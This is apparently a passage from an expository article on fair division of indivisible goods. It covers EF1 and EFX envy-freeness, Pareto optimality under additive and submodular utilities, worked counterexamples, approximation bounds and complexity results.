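The proof needs a tie-break if no allocation gives everybody positive utility, as when three people share two goods. The product of utilities is then zero for every allocation, including one that gives both goods to Alice, whom Bob and Carol would still envy if one of her goods were removed. The method therefore first finds a largest group $S$ of people who can all have positive utility at once, then maximises the product of their utilities and gives the others nothing.

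The resulting allocation is Pareto optimal. A Pareto improvement would leave everybody in $S$ with positive utility, so it could not benefit anybody outside $S$, because $S$ is already a largest group whose members can all have positive utility. Nobody inside $S$ could gain either, because the product of their utilities is already at its maximum.

EF1 holds within $S$ by the main proof. Suppose that somebody outside $S$ envied $j$ in $S$ even after the removal of any one good from $j$'s bundle. If $j$ kept one good that $j$ values, the envious person would still value at least one of the other goods in the bundle. Giving them that good would leave both with positive utility, so $S$ would again not be a largest group.

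Spliddit, a free website for dividing goods, has used this method since May 2016. Earlier that year, a user complained that the site had split five equally valued goods among three people as 3, 1 and 1. Maximizing the product gives 2, 2 and 1, because $2 \cdot 2 \cdot 1 = 4$ exceeds $3 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 = 3$.

A single good cannot be moved from one person to another if everybody must receive the same number of goods, as with hospital shifts. Mancho, Markakis and Protopapas (2025), in *Fairness Under Equal-Sized Bundles*, consider whether the envious person would stop envying the other after swapping one good with them. An allocation with the largest product meets this condition up to a factor of 1/2, meaning that after some such swap the envious person values their own bundle at least half as much as the other's. The paper shows that no better factor holds in general.

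An allocation with the largest product of utilities need not be fPO. Suppose Alice values three goods at 5, 3 and 1, and Bob values them at 4, 2 and 2. The largest product is 20, when Alice has the first good and Bob the other two. But if the goods could be split, Alice could trade half of the first good for the second. She would give up 2.5 and gain 3, while Bob would give up 2 and gain 2. If Alice instead has only the second good and Bob the other two, the allocation is fPO and EF1, although the product is only 18. Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish proved that an EF1 and fPO allocation always exists for additive utilities, as Teh (2026) recounts in *Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations*.

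### When extra goods are worth less

Additive utilities are a special case of *submodular* utilities, under which a good never adds more value to a larger bundle than to a smaller one contained in it. For example, a second umbrella is usually worth less than the first. Caragiannis and colleagues could not settle whether EF1 and PO are always compatible under submodular utilities. In 2026, two pairs of researchers independently showed that the two can conflict.

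Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar (2026), in *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity*, consider two people and six goods. We can think of each good as a tool that covers some of seven tasks, and a person's utility is the number of tasks their tools cover.

| Tool | Tasks it covers for Alice | Tasks it covers for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| $p_2$ | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |
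| $p_3$ | 3, 7 | 3, 7 |
| $q$ | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 |
| $r$ | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4 |
| $s$ | 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

There are only two PO allocations. In one, Alice has $p_1, p_2, p_3$ and $s$, and Bob has $q$ and $r$, with utilities 7 and 5. Alice's bundle still covers six tasks for Bob after we remove any one tool, so EF1 fails. The other is the mirror image, with $r$ and $s$ exchanged, and there Alice envies Bob.

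Weak PO is still compatible with EF1 here. If Alice has $p_1$, $r$ and $s$ and Bob has the rest, their utilities are 6 and 5. Bob's envy disappears when we remove $s$ from Alice's bundle. They cannot both gain, because no allocation gives Alice 7 and Bob at least 6. The PO allocation with utilities 7 and 5 improves on this one for Alice and leaves Bob's utility the same, but it is not EF1, because Bob would still envy Alice after the removal of any one good from her bundle.

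Mackenzie and Suzuki's counterexample, with two people and eight goods, shows that EF1 can be incompatible even with weak PO. There are three goods of type A and five of type B, and any four goods are worth nearly as much as all eight. EF1 holds only if each person gets four goods, but both people prefer some division into three and five.

Both counterexamples include goods that add nothing to some bundles. Teh tested whether this matters by multiplying the utilities in the eight-good example by 12 and adding 1 for every good a person holds. An extra good then always raises that person's utility, but the conflict remains.

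| Alice's goods in the EF1 allocation | Utilities (Alice, Bob) | Alice's goods in a better allocation | Utilities (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 B | (46, 50) | 1 A, 2 B | (47, 53) |
| 1 A, 3 B or 2 A, 2 B | (50, 46) | 5 B | (53, 47) |
| 3 A, 1 B | (42, 50) | 1 A, 2 B | (47, 53) |

These examples are the smallest possible. With two people and submodular utilities, an EF1 and PO allocation always exists for up to five goods. If every extra good adds value, one always exists for up to seven goods, even without submodularity.

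Mackenzie and Suzuki extend their example to more people. If a third person who wants only one private good is added, EF1 and PO still conflict. But every allocation that gives the third person that good is weakly PO, because that person cannot be made better off. To rule out weak PO for four, six or more people, they instead use several copies of the two-person example and give everybody a very small value for the goods in the other copies.

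If everybody has the same submodular utility function, maximising the smallest utility, then the next smallest and so on gives an EF1 and PO allocation. The six-tool example differs from this case only in that $r$ and $s$ are swapped in Bob's utility function. An EF1 and PO allocation also exists if one person has a submodular utility function and all the others share the same additive one.

### Approximate guarantees

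One can relax either requirement. In an α-EF1 allocation, each person values their own bundle at least α times as much as anyone else's bundle with some good removed. Mackenzie and Suzuki call an allocation α-PO if no alternative multiplies everyone's utility by more than $1/\alpha$, so 1-PO is weak PO, not PO. Some of the results cover *subadditive* utilities, a broader class in which two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values.

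| Utilities | Combination | α that is always possible | α that is not always possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| two people, submodular | α-EF1 and PO | 2/3 | above 3/4 (seven goods) |
| any number of people, submodular | α-EF1 and PO | 1/2 | above 3/4 |
| two people, submodular | EF1 and α-PO | $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ | above 23/24 (eight goods) |
| two people, subadditive | EF1 and α-PO | $1/\sqrt2$ | above $1/\sqrt2$ (eight goods) |
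| any number of people, subadditive | EF1 and α-PO | 1/2 | above $1/\sqrt2$ |

The 1/2 in the second row comes from maximising the product of utilities. Allocations that maximise this product are also PO for submodular utilities. They may violate EF1, but Caragiannis and colleagues showed that they satisfy a weaker condition that implies 1/2-EF1.

### EF1 and PO without fPO

The welfare-weight proofs in earlier sections look for a fair allocation among those that maximise a weighted sum. With indivisible goods and positive weights, all such allocations are fPO. Mackenzie and Suzuki give an example in which no fPO allocation is EF1, although some PO allocations are.

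Alice and Bob divide four goods. Goods $a$ and $b$ are worth 1 each, and $c$ and $d$ are worth 3 each. Alice can use only one of $a$ and $c$, and only one of $b$ and $d$. Bob can use only one of $a$ and $d$, and only one of $b$ and $c$. A person who holds both goods of a pair uses the more valuable one.

In each of the two fPO allocations, one person has $c$ and $d$, worth 6 to them, and the other has $a$ and $b$, worth 2. The second person values $c$ and $d$ at 3 each, so they still envy the first after either good is removed, and EF1 fails. The EF1 allocations, such as the one where Alice has $a$ and $c$ and Bob has $b$ and $d$, all have utilities (3, 4) or (4, 3). They are PO but not fPO, because a fair coin toss between the two fPO allocations gives each person an expected utility of 4, which improves on all of them.

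Small changes in the utilities do not remove the conflict. Mackenzie and Suzuki also find it with additive utilities when some items are chores. Their example has three people, one good and three chores.

For utilities like those in the four-good example, where people agree on the value of each good but differ in which combinations they can use, an EF1 and PO allocation always exists. The proof starts with an allocation that maximises the smallest utility, then the next smallest and so on, counting only the goods that people use. It then assigns the unused goods one at a time, each to somebody whom nobody envies.

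### Envy up to any good

Nobody knows whether an EFX allocation always exists for four or more people with additive utilities, even without requiring PO. According to *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation and Two Compatible* (2026), one exists for three people, and for four people with at most nine goods. An EFX allocation does not always exist for three people with submodular utilities and eight goods.

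EFX can conflict with PO when people value some goods at zero. Suppose Alice values three goods at 2, 1 and 0, and Bob values them at 2, 0 and 1. If Alice has the first two goods, Bob still envies her after we remove the second, which is worthless to him. EFX therefore requires that one person has only the first good and the other has the remaining two. This allocation is not PO, because one of those two goods is worthless to its owner and valued by the other person. The definition of EFX that Caragiannis and colleagues used avoids this conflict, because it considers removing only goods that the envious person values.

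The definitions agree when everyone places a positive value on every good, but EFX and Pareto optimality can still conflict when there are more people. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski, 2026) gives an example with four people and eight goods, found through a search with several AI models.

| Good | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
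| x | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| y | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| a | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| p | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| q | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If somebody holds x together with another good, EFX requires everybody else's bundle to be worth at least as much to them as x alone, which they value at 6 or 7. The six smaller goods are worth only 11 in total to each person, so they cannot make up enough such bundles. In every EFX allocation, therefore, one person has only x and another has only y.

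For example, suppose person 1 gets x, person 2 gets y, person 3 gets c, d and p, and person 4 gets a, b and q. Their utilities are 7, 7, 8 and 6. Giving b, c and q to person 2, y and p to person 3, and a and d to person 4 raises person 2's utility to 8 and lowers nobody's. But person 4 would then envy person 3 even if p were removed from person 3's bundle, because person 4 values y at 7.

The first of these allocations is EFX and weakly PO. Its utilities add up to 28, and no allocation has a sum above 30, the total when each good goes to an agent who values it most. All utilities are whole numbers, so making every agent better off would require a sum of at least 32. In this example, therefore, EFX conflicts with PO but not with weak PO.

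Mahabadi and colleagues show that, with nine goods, PO and α-EFX can be incompatible for every α above 2/3, where α-EFX relaxes EFX as α-EF1 relaxes EF1. When all values are positive, it is an open question whether there is a positive α for which an allocation that is both α-EFX and PO always exists. Allocations that are both EFX and PO always exist for two people with positive additive utilities, and for any number of people if each value is one of two fixed positive numbers.

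### Deciding whether a fair and efficient allocation exists

An envy-free and PO allocation may not exist. Bu and Tao (2026), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations*, determine how hard it is to decide whether one exists in a given case.

With two people and additive utilities, a Pareto improvement never creates envy, as in the example of the desk and the lamp. So if an envy-free allocation exists, there is also one that is both envy-free and PO. Deciding whether an envy-free allocation exists is *NP-complete*. A proposed allocation can be checked quickly, but no known method finds an envy-free one quickly in every case. If both people have the same values, the task is to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

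With three or more people, a Pareto improvement can create envy, so finding an envy-free allocation does not show that an envy-free and PO allocation exists. Verifying a proposed allocation also requires ruling out every possible improvement on it. Bu and Tao show that, for additive utilities, deciding whether an envy-free and PO allocation exists is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, the class that contains questions of the form "is there an allocation such that no other allocation improves on it?". This holds even for a fixed number of people, as long as that number is large enough. If every good is worth 0 or 1 to each person, checking whether an allocation is PO is easy, and the problem is only NP-complete. If values of 0, 1 and 2 are possible and the number of people is unlimited, it is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete.

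With additive utilities, checking whether a given allocation is PO is hard even for two people, but checking whether it is fPO is easy because the linear program that maximizes the total gain needs only one variable for each pair of a person and a good.

Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar prove that with submodular utilities, it is *NP-hard* to decide whether an allocation exists that satisfies both PO and the weaker fairness condition EF1. NP-hard means at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The result holds even for three people, one of whom has additive utilities.
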